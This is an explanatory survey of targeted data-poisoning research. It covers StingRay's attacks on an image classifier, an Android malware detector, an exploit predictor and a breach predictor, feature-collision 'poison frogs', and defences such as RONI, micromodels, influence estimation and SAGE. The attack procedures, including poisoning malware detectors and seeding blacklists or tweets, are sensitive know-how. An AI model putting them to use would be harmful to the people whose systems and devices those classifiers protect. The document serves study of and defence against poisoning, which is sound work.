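A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. Write H₃(x) for the numbers that the third layer produces from an image x. Two images can be almost identical pixel by pixel and still have very different values of H₃. Mallory uses this to change a cat photograph x so that it still looks like a cat to a person, while H₃(x) moves towards H₃(t), the values for the dog. For each pixel value x_j she computes

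∂‖H₃(t) − H₃(x)‖ / ∂x_j,

which is the rate at which the distance between the two sets of numbers changes as she changes that pixel value. She then alters the values that matter most. The procedure adapts JSMA, an evasion attack that selects pixels in a similar way but pushes an image towards a class rather than towards one particular image. An earlier layer would make the poison more likely to work on a network other than Mallory's, but she would have to change the images more.

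Suciu and colleagues allowed changes to less than 3.5% of each image, or fewer than 110 "pixels". An image of this size has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Since 3.5% of 3,072 is about 108, they were evidently counting colour values. They took the limit on visible changes from an earlier user study, in which people still labelled images correctly with up to 14% of the pixels altered. They did not ask annotators to label the StingRay images, so it is a reasonable assumption, but untested in this experiment, that the poison would receive clean labels.

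The experiment used 100 target images, spread evenly over the ten classes, and allowed at most 64 poison images for each target. The desired label was always the class that the classifier ranked second. If it ranked "dog" first and "cat" second for a picture of a dog, Mallory aimed for "cat".

When the attacker had full knowledge of Alice's system, the attack succeeded on 70 of the 100 targets, with an average PDR of 0.97. The paper gives the average number of poison images needed as 16, but its detailed results for the same attacker list a mean of 18 and a median of 16, so the 16 is probably the median.

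The 70% success rate is higher than most attackers could expect, because the desired label was the network's second guess. Of the nine wrong labels, that is the one the network was already closest to giving. An attacker who needs the dog classified as a ship would probably fail more often, but the experiment didn't test this. The sample of 100 targets is also small, giving a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Xu and colleagues later found that success varies widely between CIFAR-10 images, even within one class.

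### The images that went with the target

To change the label of one dog, Mallory lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. This drop, a PDR of 0.97, amounts to a net increase of 0.03 × 7,800, or 234, errors in every 10,000 images. Suciu and colleagues rounded the PDR to two decimal places, so the true average could be anywhere from about 195 to 273. Because these are net figures, the number of correct decisions that became wrong may be higher.

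Alice could easily miss this drop if she tests her network on only 1,000 images, because the 95% margin on its accuracy is then about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the drop. The size of her test set doesn't change the harm to the bystanders. That harm is simulated here, because nobody owns a CIFAR-10 photograph in the way that Bob owns his app, but in a deployed classifier each of those images could belong to someone.

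Suciu and colleagues found that the lost accuracy came from test images similar to the target, which the network now also gave the attacker's desired label. This is unsurprising because Mallory matches the target only at the third layer of the network, where many photographs of similar dogs probably produce similar numbers. The poison images produce those numbers and carry the label "cat" in the training data, so the network learns to label similar dogs "cat" as well. Her choice of label may add to the problem. If "cat" was a close second for the target, it was probably a close second for similar images, so the change that makes the network mislabel the target can make it mislabel them too.

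In the extreme case, the whole net loss of 234 would be among the 1,000 dogs in a test set of 10,000, and the network's accuracy on dogs would drop by 23 percentage points. Suciu and colleagues don't break the loss down by class, and some of the similar images may have come from other classes.

The StingRay paper concludes that the boundary between an attack on one image and an attack on its class is thin and hard to find, even for an attacker who knows everything. It suggests that Mallory could make her poison more specific to the target by comparing images at another layer or by changing how far she alters them. This would reduce the damage but require more poison images. The paper does not report testing either change.

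Their finding also bears on a hypothesis they raise at the end of the paper. Neural networks can memorise individual training examples, even ones with random labels, so StingRay might work by making the network memorise a wrong answer for the target while still treating everything else normally. They call their results consistent with this and leave the test to others. But a network that had only memorised an answer for one dog should not have started to mislabel similar ones, so at least part of the effect on the image classifier looks like ordinary generalisation from the poison.

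If the damage comes from neighbours, a target with few neighbours should cause less of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, argue this for outliers, images that differ from most of their class. The decision boundary can move around an outlier without much effect on accuracy, because few other images lie there. An unusual photograph would then be a better target, because it should be easier to flip and attacking it should harm fewer bystanders. StingRay's 100 targets were spread evenly over the classes, and the StingRay paper does not give the PDR for unusual and typical images separately.

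Later work suggests that spillover depends heavily on the attack. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested Witches' Brew, a newer attack on image classifiers. They made poison from a single photograph of a car, then showed the poisoned network the same car from other angles. The attack mostly failed unless the test photographs were taken from close to the original angle. Poison that rarely works on other views of the same car seems unlikely to affect many different cars, although the researchers did not count flips among other cars in this test.

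For an attacker in the physical world, such precision is a drawback. A camera will rarely record the car from exactly the angle in Mallory's photograph, so she needs the classifier to mislabel it from every angle, preferably without mislabeling other cars. Chen and colleagues changed the method so that it succeeded on more views. Accuracy on the validation images stayed about the same, so the wrong label can spread to some extent without visibly lowering accuracy.

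### What Mallory expects and what she gets

All of this assumes an attacker who knows everything about Alice's classifier. Suciu and colleagues also tested ten weaker ones, each short of one kind of knowledge or control. For each attacker they report three success rates:

- Perceived success is the share of attacks that work on Mallory's surrogate.
- Actual success is the share that work on Alice's classifier when Mallory releases only the poison that worked on her surrogate.
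- Potential success is the share that would work on Alice's classifier if Mallory released her poison for every target, including those on which it had seemed to fail.

The PDR comes in the same three versions. The table below leaves out the potential PDR, which never differs from the actual PDR by more than 0.01. In these experiments, Suciu and colleagues did not filter out poison images that individually had too much effect.

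| What Mallory has to work with | Perceived success | Actual success | Potential success | Perceived PDR | Actual PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and control | 78% | 70% | 74% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Only the central 39% of each image | 87% | 63% | 67% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Only the central 66% of each image | 84% | 71% | 74% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A surrogate with one layer fewer | 83% | 65% | 68% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
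| A surrogate with a narrower final part | 75% | 67% | 72% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 35,000 of Alice's 50,000 training images | 73% | 68% | 76% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 80% of Alice's images plus others, 45,000 in all | 82% | 69% | 74% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 80% of Alice's images plus others, 50,000 in all | 70% | 62% | 68% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Control over 25% of each image | 80% | 70% | 72% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Control over 50% of each image | 80% | 71% | 76% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
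| Control over 75% of each image | 83% | 78% | 79% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 39% and 66% appear to be the share of the image that Mallory knows, although a caption in the paper describes them as the share Mallory does not know. To simulate this attacker, Suciu and colleagues removed a border three or six pixels wide from each image. Removing a six-pixel border from a 32-by-32 image leaves 20 by 20 pixels, which is 39% of the original. They also refer to known central pixels in the slides for their 2018 talk.

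Every attacker in the table overestimated her success, by between 5 and 24 percentage points. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because actual success counts only attacks that first worked on the surrogate and so can never exceed perceived success. Potential success is the fairer comparison, and most of the attackers' estimates were closer to it. The attacker with 35,000 of Alice's images underestimated her potential success, expecting 73% when it was 76%. The attacker who knew only the centre of each image was furthest off, expecting 87% when her potential success was 67%.

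*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), which presents a later attack on the same kind of classifier, offers a reason for such failures. Poison made with a single surrogate fits that network's particular state too closely and then fails to work on new networks. StingRay is prone to this problem because Mallory stops adding images once one surrogate misclassifies the target.

The row for full knowledge shows how much results can vary by chance. This attacker's surrogate was a copy of Alice's classifier, yet 8 of the 78 attacks that worked on the copy failed on the original, and 4 of the 22 that failed on the copy would have worked on the original. Chance in training therefore changed 12 of 100 outcomes, so a difference of a few points between two rows means little. Mallory succeeded 78% of the time when she could alter only three quarters of each image, against 70% with full control.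 Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous as a group. That may be right, but eight points on 100 targets is weak evidence. The same caution applies to the finding that the attacker with 50,000 images succeeded less often than the one with 45,000. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of her images that Alice did not have, since poison seems to work better when the image it was made from is also in the victim's training set.

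The table does support the broader claim that hiding information from Mallory did not protect this classifier much. The actual success rate stayed between 62% and 78% for all eleven attackers. In the same paper, an evasion attack called JSMA seemed to work 99% of the time but fooled the victim only 10% of the time when the attacker's surrogate had one layer fewer than the victim's network. The comparison is rough because JSMA was attacking a network that classifies handwritten digits.

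Mallory's estimates of the damage were more accurate. In nine of the eleven rows, the perceived PDR is within 0.01 of the actual one, and the largest gap is 0.03. Suciu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily judge the damage she will do. This is true of its rough size, but all the actual values lie between 0.95 and 0.97, so any guess in that range would have been nearly right. The estimates were much less useful for telling a more harmful attack from a less harmful one. One attacker expected Alice's accuracy to fall by 2% and another expected 7%, but it fell by 4% in both cases.

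Using few poison images does not guarantee little collateral damage. The two attackers who knew only the centre of each image needed 8 poison images on average, half as many as most of the others, because their surrogate models began misclassifying the target sooner. Yet Alice's classifier lost at least as much accuracy to them as to the attacker with full knowledge.

### How much of each batch was poison

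Suciu and colleagues first trained Alice's network on clean data, then updated it with a few extra batches containing the poison. A batch is a small group of images that a network processes between adjustments. Each extra batch held 32 images, and they tried making 4, 16 or 32 of them poison. They kept the number that gave the highest success rate but didn't report which it was. The poison was therefore much more concentrated in these batches than it would have been if mixed into the full training set of 50,000, where 16 images are about 0.03% and the full budget of 64 is about 0.13%.

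Shafahi and colleagues objected within months that StingRay needs poison to fill at least 12.5% of every batch, and up to 100%, which "may be unrealistic in practice". Their own attack doesn't control the batches and poisons less than 0.1% of the training data. Two of them, Octavian Suciu and Tudor Dumitraș, also co-wrote the StingRay paper.

The objection is serious because, in ordinary training, Alice shuffles all her images before dividing them into batches. If 16 of them are poison, the chance that a given batch of 32 contains four or more is less than one in a billion. Mallory therefore needs some way to influence which images Alice uses together and when.

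Mallory might be able to control enough of the training data in some systems. Suciu and colleagues considered classifiers that their operators update over time, where an attacker needs to control only some of the new batches. If a small photo service updates its classifier every night on that day's uploads, and 112 other customers each upload one picture, Mallory's 16 make up 12.5% of the batch. For a service with a million uploads a day, she would need well over 100,000 images to reach the same share. Alice can also unknowingly defeat the plan by mixing the new images with a large sample of old ones.

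The concentration of poison also affects the measured damage. Suciu and colleagues warn that an attack may become indiscriminate if a batch contains too much poison and the network adjusts too strongly to each batch. Some of the 234 extra errors may therefore come from concentrating the poisoned images in a batch rather than from the images themselves. If the same 16 images were spread thinly through the training data, they might do less harm to other dogs but might also fail to change the target's label. The experiment does not separate the two effects, so neither the 70% nor the 0.97 carries over to a classifier that Alice trains in the usual way.

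Two years later, Huang and colleagues showed that targeted poisoning can work without control over the batches. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks that the victim trained from scratch, with random starting values and a random batch order unknown to the attacker. To make poison that would work at any point in such training, they prepared it against 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage. This takes more resources than StingRay's short loop. They reported that making 500 poison images takes about six hours on one graphics processor. Those 500 images are 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and roughly thirty times as many as StingRay needed when the attacker could fill the batches.

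## Security classifiers attacked with StingRay, and the defences that failed

StingRay's attacks on the image classifier usually succeeded, but they lowered its accuracy by about 3%. Suciu and colleagues also attacked three security classifiers: a detector of malicious Android apps, a predictor of software exploits and a predictor of data breaches. These attacks failed more often, and the measured damage was smaller. The three defences tested in the same study stopped few attacks and sometimes harmed the classifier more than the poison had.

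### Malware that a detector learns to accept

Mallory has written a malicious Android app and wants Alice's detector to label it benign. The detector is a reimplementation of Drebin. It gives each of 545,333 features a weight, adds up the weights of an app's features, and labels the app malicious if the total is high enough. Training sets the weights, so Mallory has to influence training to lower the weights of enough of her app's features.

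As with the images, the attacker starts from examples that already have the label she wants, in this case benign apps, and adds ten of her own app's features to each. Training on these apps lowers the weights of the added features. Suciu and colleagues allowed up to 425 poison apps per target, or 0.5% of the training set. They mixed the poison with the clean apps and trained the detector from scratch, so these results, unlike those for the image classifier, don't depend on control over the training batches.

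Half of the 1,717 attacks succeeded. The successful ones needed 77 poison apps on average, less than 0.1% of the training data, and the PDR was 0.99. Most of the failed attacks reached the limit of 425 poison apps. Some malicious apps may lie too far from the decision boundary, but the study does not establish what makes a target hard to attack.

A PDR of 0.99 is a small loss for Alice, but its effect on the people whose phones she protects depends on which apps the classifier gets wrong. In the earlier example, the test set has 10,000 apps, of which 450 are malicious. If the whole loss comes from missed malware, the classifier misses about eight more malicious apps in addition to Mallory's. The published ratio is rounded, so the number could be anywhere from four to twelve.

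The damage may be smaller than on the image classifier because Drebin is linear. Changing the weights of a few dozen features affects only the apps that have those features, whereas a neural network uses the same internal features for many different images. The experiments don't test this explanation.

The attacks also depend on the altered apps keeping their benign labels. To test this, Suciu and colleagues built real poison apps for 549 targets and submitted 19,632 of them to VirusTotal. They could add only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. VirusTotal returned malicious verdicts for 9,096 of the apps. For 7,785 of these, the added features were probably not the cause, because antivirus products seem to have started flagging the original apps after Drebin's creators labelled them benign. Of the remaining 11,847 apps, 89% kept their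 benign label. Mallory would therefore benefit from checking an app's current verdict before altering it.

Hiding information from the attacker helped much more here than it did for the image classifier. An attacker who knew only 20% of the features succeeded against 3% of the targets, and one who knew 60% succeeded against 12%. An attacker who knew everything but could change only manifest features succeeded against 32%.

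### When Mallory cannot add training examples

Mallory has built an exploit for a known software vulnerability and doesn't want the exploit predictor to warn her future victims. She can't submit new training examples, because every example is a vulnerability listed in public databases. But the predictor also uses Twitter posts, so she can influence it by tweeting.

Mallory picks up to 20 vulnerabilities that resemble her own, have no known exploit and have attracted few tweets. She then uses a network of accounts to tweet about them in words that normally appear in tweets about her own vulnerability, so the predictor learns to associate those words with vulnerabilities that nobody exploits. Her tweets can't change the labels, which depend on whether an exploit exists. She also can't change the severity scores, the database entries or other people's tweets. Only 6% of 1,932 simulated attacks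 succeeded, using seven vulnerabilities on average, with a PDR of 1.00. Suciu and colleagues explain that when the data contain few similar vulnerabilities, Mallory would need to use more than 20 to change the prediction.

In the breach experiment, Mallory plans to break into an organisation and wants the predictor to rate it as safe, which would be a false negative. This time the target has an innocent owner, Bob, who represents the organisation and loses a warning he might have acted on.

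The predictor is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 74 features that an outsider can observe, such as misconfigured servers and whether an organisation's internet addresses appear on blacklists. Mallory causes up to 50 organisations with no reported breach to be blacklisted, so that the predictor stops linking blacklisting to breaches. She can tamper with a blacklist that covers many organisations, or break into a few organisations and send malicious traffic from their servers, which affects their record on every blacklist.

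Of the 2,002 attacks, 34% succeeded, with 18 altered organisations on average and a PDR of 0.98. The attacker who could influence fewer features succeeded 5% of the time, and the other attacker 63%. The data set contains only 382 organisations with a reported breach, so many attacks must have shared a target. The results are therefore weaker evidence than 2,002 attacks on separate targets would be.

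The organisations that Mallory gets blacklisted are bystanders too. Other companies may block their email, and some of the blacklisted organisations have had an intruder on their servers. The PDR can't include this harm because it occurs before anyone trains the classifier.

### Why neither number is enough

| Classifier | Pristine score | Attacks | Success rate | Average number of poison examples | PDR |
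|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 78% accuracy | 100 | 70% | 16 | 0.97 |
| Android malware | 94% F1 | 1,717 | 50% | 77 | 0.99 |
| Exploits | 40% F1 | 1,932 | 6% | 7 | 1.00 |
| Data breaches | 60% F1 | 2,002 | 34% | 18 | 0.98 |

The attack on the exploit predictor has the best PDR in the table and the lowest success rate. Ineffective poison leaves the classifier unchanged, so a PDR near 1 can mean either that Mallory changed the target's classification with little collateral damage or that her attack failed.

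The malware attacker who knew 20% of the features made poison that worked on her surrogate for 79% of the targets, so she released it for those, but it worked on Alice's detector for only 3%. The PDR was 0.99, the same as for the attacker with full knowledge, who succeeded half the time.

A success rate alone is just as ambiguous. If poison made the detector call every app benign, the success rate would be 100%, because every malicious target would receive the label Mallory wanted. Researchers therefore need to report both numbers, and preferably the PDR of the successful attacks separately. For example, if the failed attacks on the exploit predictor did no damage and each of the successful 6% reduced its performance by 8%, the mean PDR over all attempts would be 1 − 0.06 × 0.08, or 0.995, which still rounds to 1.00.

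### The spam filter of 2008 and a defence called RONI

The best-known of the three defences comes from Nelson and colleagues' study of the SpamBayes filter. They simulated their focused attack, in which a contractor tries to get a competitor's bid blocked, on an inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam. Each attack email had the header of a real spam message.

An attacker who guessed 30% of the words needed 300 attack emails to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. With half of the words guessed, 100 attack emails caused the filter to misclassify 32% of the targets.

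Partial guesses work because a correct guess helps the attack much more than a miss hurts it. In the earlier example, 300 attack emails raised the raw spam score of the competitor's name from 0 to about 0.93. A word that the contractor fails to guess, and that appears in 20 of the 2,500 spam emails and 20 of the 2,500 legitimate ones, starts with a score of 0.5. The attack emails add to the spam without containing the word, so the share of spam emails that contain it falls to 20/2,800 and its score falls to 0.47.

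Nelson and colleagues measured the focused attack's effect only on the 20 targets, so their study gives no figure comparable to a PDR for that attack. Other legitimate emails that mention the competitor, including the client's own correspondence about the bid, would probably score higher too.

Their proposed defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each training email before the filter learns from it:

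1. Draw 20 emails at random from the inbox as a small training set and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email under test.
3. Count how many more of the 50 validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and take the average.
5. Discard the email if the average damage is too large.

RONI perfectly distinguished dictionary-attack emails from ordinary spam, because they contain so many ordinary words that each one does measurable damage. Adding a single dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between these values separates the two kinds of email. But RONI could not distinguish focused-attack emails from ordinary spam.

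### How a targeted attack gets past RONI

Nelson and colleagues explain that RONI fails here because it measures damage on emails Alice already has, while the contractor is targeting a bid email that will arrive later. If the bid isn't in the validation set, RONI's measurement doesn't include a change in its label.

Including the bid would hardly help. A poison email that changed the bid's classification would change one decision out of 50, and ordinary spam can change more than four. Alice would have to discard much of her legitimate data to detect a difference that small.

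A single poison email is also usually too weak to get the target misclassified. Suppose the bid is 1 point below the spam threshold and each of 50 poison emails adds 0.03 points. Together they add 1.5 points, so the filter blocks the bid, but any one of them alone would leave it in the inbox. RONI tests the emails one at a time, so all 50 appear harmless.

StingRay checks the effect of each poison example and sends Alice only those that pass. RONI uses a similar test, so these examples are even harder for it to filter out.

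RONI detects poisoning by looking for lost performance, which Mallory's second goal is to avoid. The closer she keeps the PDR to 1, the less RONI can detect.

### Testing three defences against StingRay

Suciu and colleagues tested a version of RONI that doesn't need a separate set of clean examples. It first removes examples that do a lot of damage, then lowers the threshold for removal in each round.

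They also built a target-aware version, which measures an example's effect on the target alone. It draws small training sets that each produce a classifier that labels the target correctly, adds the example being tested to each set, retrains, and counts how many of the new classifiers get the target wrong. The sets are small because one example has more effect in them than it would among thousands. But Alice must already know which input the classifier got wrong and what its true label is. Bob might tell her if her detector blocked his app, but a malware author will not tell her that his app got through.

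The third defence, micromodels, comes from research on network intrusion. Alice splits her training data by date, trains a separate classifier on each period, and has these classifiers vote on every training example. A short attack should corrupt only a few of the classifiers.

The table gives the share of successful attacks that each defence reversed, followed by the PDR afterwards.

| Classifier | PDR after the attack | RONI | Target-aware RONI | Micromodels |
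|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 0.99 | 0%, 0.98 | 15%, 0.98 | Rejected all training data |
| Exploits | 1.00 | 0%, 0.97 | 40%, 0.67 | 0%, 0.33 |
| Data breaches | 0.98 | Ran out of time | 20%, 0.96 | 55%, 0.91 |

None of the defences was usable on the image classifier. Both versions of RONI would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold, and micromodels need reliable dates, which the images lacked. RONI also often ran out of time on the malware detector, so the malware results cover only 97 of the roughly 860 successful attacks.

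Where RONI did run, it reversed no attacks and slightly reduced the classifiers' performance. The target-aware version did best on the exploit predictor, probably because those attacks altered only a few vulnerabilities, so each had a larger effect. Lowering the threshold catches more poison but also removes more honest examples, and Mallory can respond with poison examples that each have a smaller effect.

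Wherever a figure is available, the PDR was lower after the defence than after the attack. The drop was largest for the exploit predictor. The attacks had not measurably reduced its performance, but target-aware RONI lowered its F1 score by a third and micromodels lowered it by two thirds. Micromodels identified the altered vulnerabilities, but they also marked a large share of the exploited ones as suspicious, and a predictor can't learn to recognise exploited vulnerabilities from only a few examples.

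If the pristine predictor correctly flags 43 of the 107 exploited vulnerabilities in the test set and precision stays at 40%, a predictor with a PDR of 0.67 would correctly flag about 22, and one with a PDR of 0.33 only eight or nine. The defence meant to stop Mallory from suppressing one warning would itself suppress more than 30, even in a month with no attack.

The 2008 study by Nelson and colleagues contains an early example of the same problem. They tried a second defence against the dictionary attack, in which the filter adjusted its thresholds to the scores in the training data. The defence stopped the filter from marking legitimate mail as spam, but it also moved almost all real spam into the "unsure" category, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

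The only defence that arguably succeeded was Micromodels on the breach predictor. It reversed more than half of the successful attacks and left the predictor with 91% of its performance. The performance loss occurs even without an attack, so whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often Alice expects one.

### Starting from a suspicious prediction

Alice can look at individual predictions instead of overall performance. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) builds on the observation that a few poison examples can change a prediction only if each has an unusually strong influence on it. The prediction for a poisoned target therefore depends heavily on a small group of training examples, while most predictions depend a little on many.

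To measure this, they save the classifier's parameters at several points during training. At each point k, they compute the gradient of the loss for a training example z and for the suspected target t, using the label that the finished classifier gives to t. The gradient shows how training on an example would change the parameters. If the two gradients point in the same direction, training on z also pushes the classifier towards its answer for t. The influence of z on t is, up to a constant,

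Σₖ ηₖ cos(∇ℓ(z, wₖ), ∇ℓ(t, wₖ)),

where wₖ stands for the parameters at point k and ηₖ for the learning rate, the size of the training steps.

Earlier methods multiplied the gradients without scaling them to the same length. This hid the poison, because a classifier often learns poison examples quickly and confidently, which makes their loss and gradients tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. When they ranked the training images by how much each one led the network to call a new zero an airplane, the scaled versions consistently put the training zeros at the top, and no earlier method did.

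The defence ranks suspected targets by how extreme the strongest influences of training examples on them are. For the top-ranked target, it removes the most influential training examples and retrains the classifier, repeating this until the classifier no longer gives the target the suspicious label.

One test used the attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, with 50 poison images in a training set of 25,000. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 77.9% to zero while removing only 0.02% of the clean images, about five per attack, and accuracy stayed at 87.1%. In a test on a language model that classifies film reviews, the defence reduced the success rate from 97.9% to zero, and accuracy rose slightly. The largest loss of accuracy in the main tests was 0.1 percentage points, against a backdoor attack on images, so the defence does almost no damage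 as measured by PDR.

The zeros need careful interpretation because the procedure runs until the attack fails. It also stops as soon as the classifier no longer assigns the attacker's desired label, even if it assigns a different wrong one. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the procedure a real target in these tests. Finding the target is a separate task, and in the image experiment the true target ranked first about three times out of four.

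An attacker can try to avoid detection by making the poison less influential. When Hammoudeh and Lowd simulated this, the target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28, and the attacks succeeded less often. The detection method is weaker against very small sets of poison examples, and against sets so large (for example, 10% of the data) that they no longer look unusual.

### Starting from a few confirmed poison examples

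Alice may have no suspicious prediction to start from, especially if the target is malware that nobody has noticed. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that an investigator has examined a few training images and confirmed some as poison. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, of which two are poison and 20 are clean, with two clean images from each of the ten classes.

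A neural network trained on a different collection of photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. SAGE compares every unchecked training image i with the 22 checked ones and computes

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where gⱼ is 1 if checked image j is poison and 0 if it is clean, sim measures similarity, and τ controls how much the closest images dominate. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or 0.09. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5, so the image has to be much closer to the known poison than to the clean examples.

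Han and colleagues tested SAGE with 500 poison images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. They used three targeted attacks at three strengths each, with 20 attempts per setting, and repeated one attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Attack | Success without SAGE | Success with SAGE | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision, CIFAR-10 | 15–35% | 0% | −0.3 to −2.0 |
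| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 95–100% | 0% | −0.3 to −0.9 |
| Gradient Matching, CIFAR-10 | 75–100% | 0–5% | −4.6 to −5.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet | 30% | 10% | +0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poison images on average and discarded no more than 2% of the training data. Each setting had 20 attempts, so even where none succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. On Tiny ImageNet, the number of successful attacks fell from six to two.

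The loss of accuracy against Gradient Matching looks high. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.8%, a ratio of 0.947. An attack that did this much damage would exceed the 5% limit that Hong and colleagues set for targeted poisoning. The drop means about 500 more errors in 10,000 decisions, twice as many as StingRay caused on its image classifier.

However, much of that loss may not be due to SAGE. Deep k-NN, a rival defence in the same test, removed only 205 to 242 images, less than 0.5% of the training data, but accuracy also fell by about five points. At the lowest attack strength it found just 19 of the 500 poison images, yet the attack's success rate dropped from 75% to 10%. Removing so few images seems unlikely to have caused either change. Perhaps the networks trained after a defence were trained differently from the undefended ones. Han and colleagues don't report retraining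 a network in exactly the same way on the full poisoned data, which would show whether the training caused the changes.

SAGE also depends on someone finding the first poison images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of this type of poison, so confirming even two may take forensic work. The clean examples must also cover every class. When the researchers picked these examples at random, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

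Mallory could respond by making her poison images less alike, though this would somewhat weaken their effect on the target. Han and colleagues describe this attack but did not test it. They also caution that SAGE may work less well on data unlike ordinary photographs, and a malware detector would need a different way to measure similarity. Neither they nor Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their defences against StingRay or on any of the three security classifiers.

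## One poison image against a dog-and-fish classifier

StingRay typically needed about 16 poison images to change the label of one photograph, and the victim's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. A few months later, Shafahi and colleagues used one poison image per target and changed the label of every target they tried, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. The attacker achieved both goals almost completely, but the victim retrained only the last layer of a network.

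### Feature collision

Developers with few labelled images often use transfer learning. They take a network that someone else has trained on a large public collection, keep all its layers except the last, and train a new last layer on their own images. The kept layers stay frozen and turn each image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. The new last layer classifies images by these features alone. Many such networks are public, so Mallory can compute f for any image without seeing Alice's training data.

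Suppose the target t is a photograph of a fish that Mallory wants labelled "dog". She takes a photograph of a dog, the base image b, and searches for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the fish, which is small when the network represents the two images almost identically. The second is the squared distance between the pixel values of x and those of the dog, which is small when a person still sees the same dog. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. If β is too large, x still looks just like the dog, but its features stay far from the fish's.

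Mallory starts from the dog and alternates two steps, with λ as the step size:

1. Move the features towards the target's: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖².
2. Pull the image back towards the dog: x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ).

The second step takes a weighted average of x̂ and the original dog image. If λβ is 0.25, the new image is four fifths x̂ and one fifth the dog. Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds or once the two sets of features were less than 3 units apart. The smallest distance between any two training images was 3 units.

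The pristine classifier would classify the finished poison as a fish. Alice's labeller sees a dog and labels it "dog", so training shifts the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side, where the target usually ends up too. The classifier's scores for the poison p and the target differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖, where w is the list of weights in the last layer, and Mallory has made the second factor small. Feature collision matches the poison and target just before the decision, whereas StingRay matched them only at the third layer, so later layers could still separate them.

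### 1,099 attacks

The test used InceptionV3, a public image network, with 900 dog images and 900 fish images for training. The test set contained 698 other dog images and 401 other fish images. Each of these 1,099 images was the target once, with its own poison image and a newly trained last layer. The classifier gave every target the wrong label, with a median confidence of 99.6%.

A few of these successes needed no poison. The pristine classifier was 99.5% accurate, so it already misclassified five or six of the test images, and because there are only two labels, the wrong label is always the one Mallory wants. Excluding those images leaves more than 1,090 successes and no failures.

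The average drop of 0.2 points gives a PDR of 99.3/99.5, or about 0.998. The worst drop, 0.4 points, gives about 0.996. On 1,099 test images, the classifier makes a net two or so fewer correct decisions in the average attack and four in the worst. In each case, one of these is presumably the target itself, since it came from the test set, which leaves about one other image in the average attack and three in the worst. StingRay's average loss on CIFAR-10 would have been about 26 images in a test set of this size. Alice could not have noticed the average drop from her test score, because the score's standard error is also about 0.2 points.

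Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% with the 57% that Koh and Liang (2017) achieved in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using the same network and the same two animals. Koh and Liang altered an existing training image instead of adding one. They adjusted the image step by step, retraining after each step, using an influence function, which estimates how a small change to one training image would change the classifier's loss on a given test image. Altering one training image changed the prediction for 335 of 591 correctly classified test images. Altering two changed it for 77% of the 591, and altering ten changed it for all but one.

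The two attacks, however, had different limits on how much the image could change. Koh and Liang's altered image had to round to the same 8-bit colour values as the original, so an ordinary image file could not store the difference. The main test of feature collision set no fixed limit. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a limit of two steps out of 255 per colour value, which they describe as Koh and Liang's, and still succeeded every time. Some of the gap between 57% and 100% may come from the looser limit. The collateral damage can't be compared, because Koh and Liang did not report accuracy on the other test images.

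### More weights than examples

Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Here, the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, including the poison. Each image puts one condition on the weights, and when there are more weights than conditions, there are normally many ways to meet them all. Alice's training was therefore practically certain to learn the label "dog" for the poison, even though it lay among the fish in feature space.

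More classes help the attacker here, because each adds 2,048 weights to the last layer. When Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat images, the layer had 6,144 weights for about 2,700 images, and all 100 attacks succeeded. They give only one accuracy figure, 96.4%, so the PDR can't be calculated. With 50,000 training images in ten classes, the layer would have 20,480 weights, fewer than the number of images, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

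### A large turn with little damage

Shafahi and colleagues found that the poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, measured as the angle between the weights of the clean and poisoned classifiers. One might expect a rotation this large to change many other decisions.

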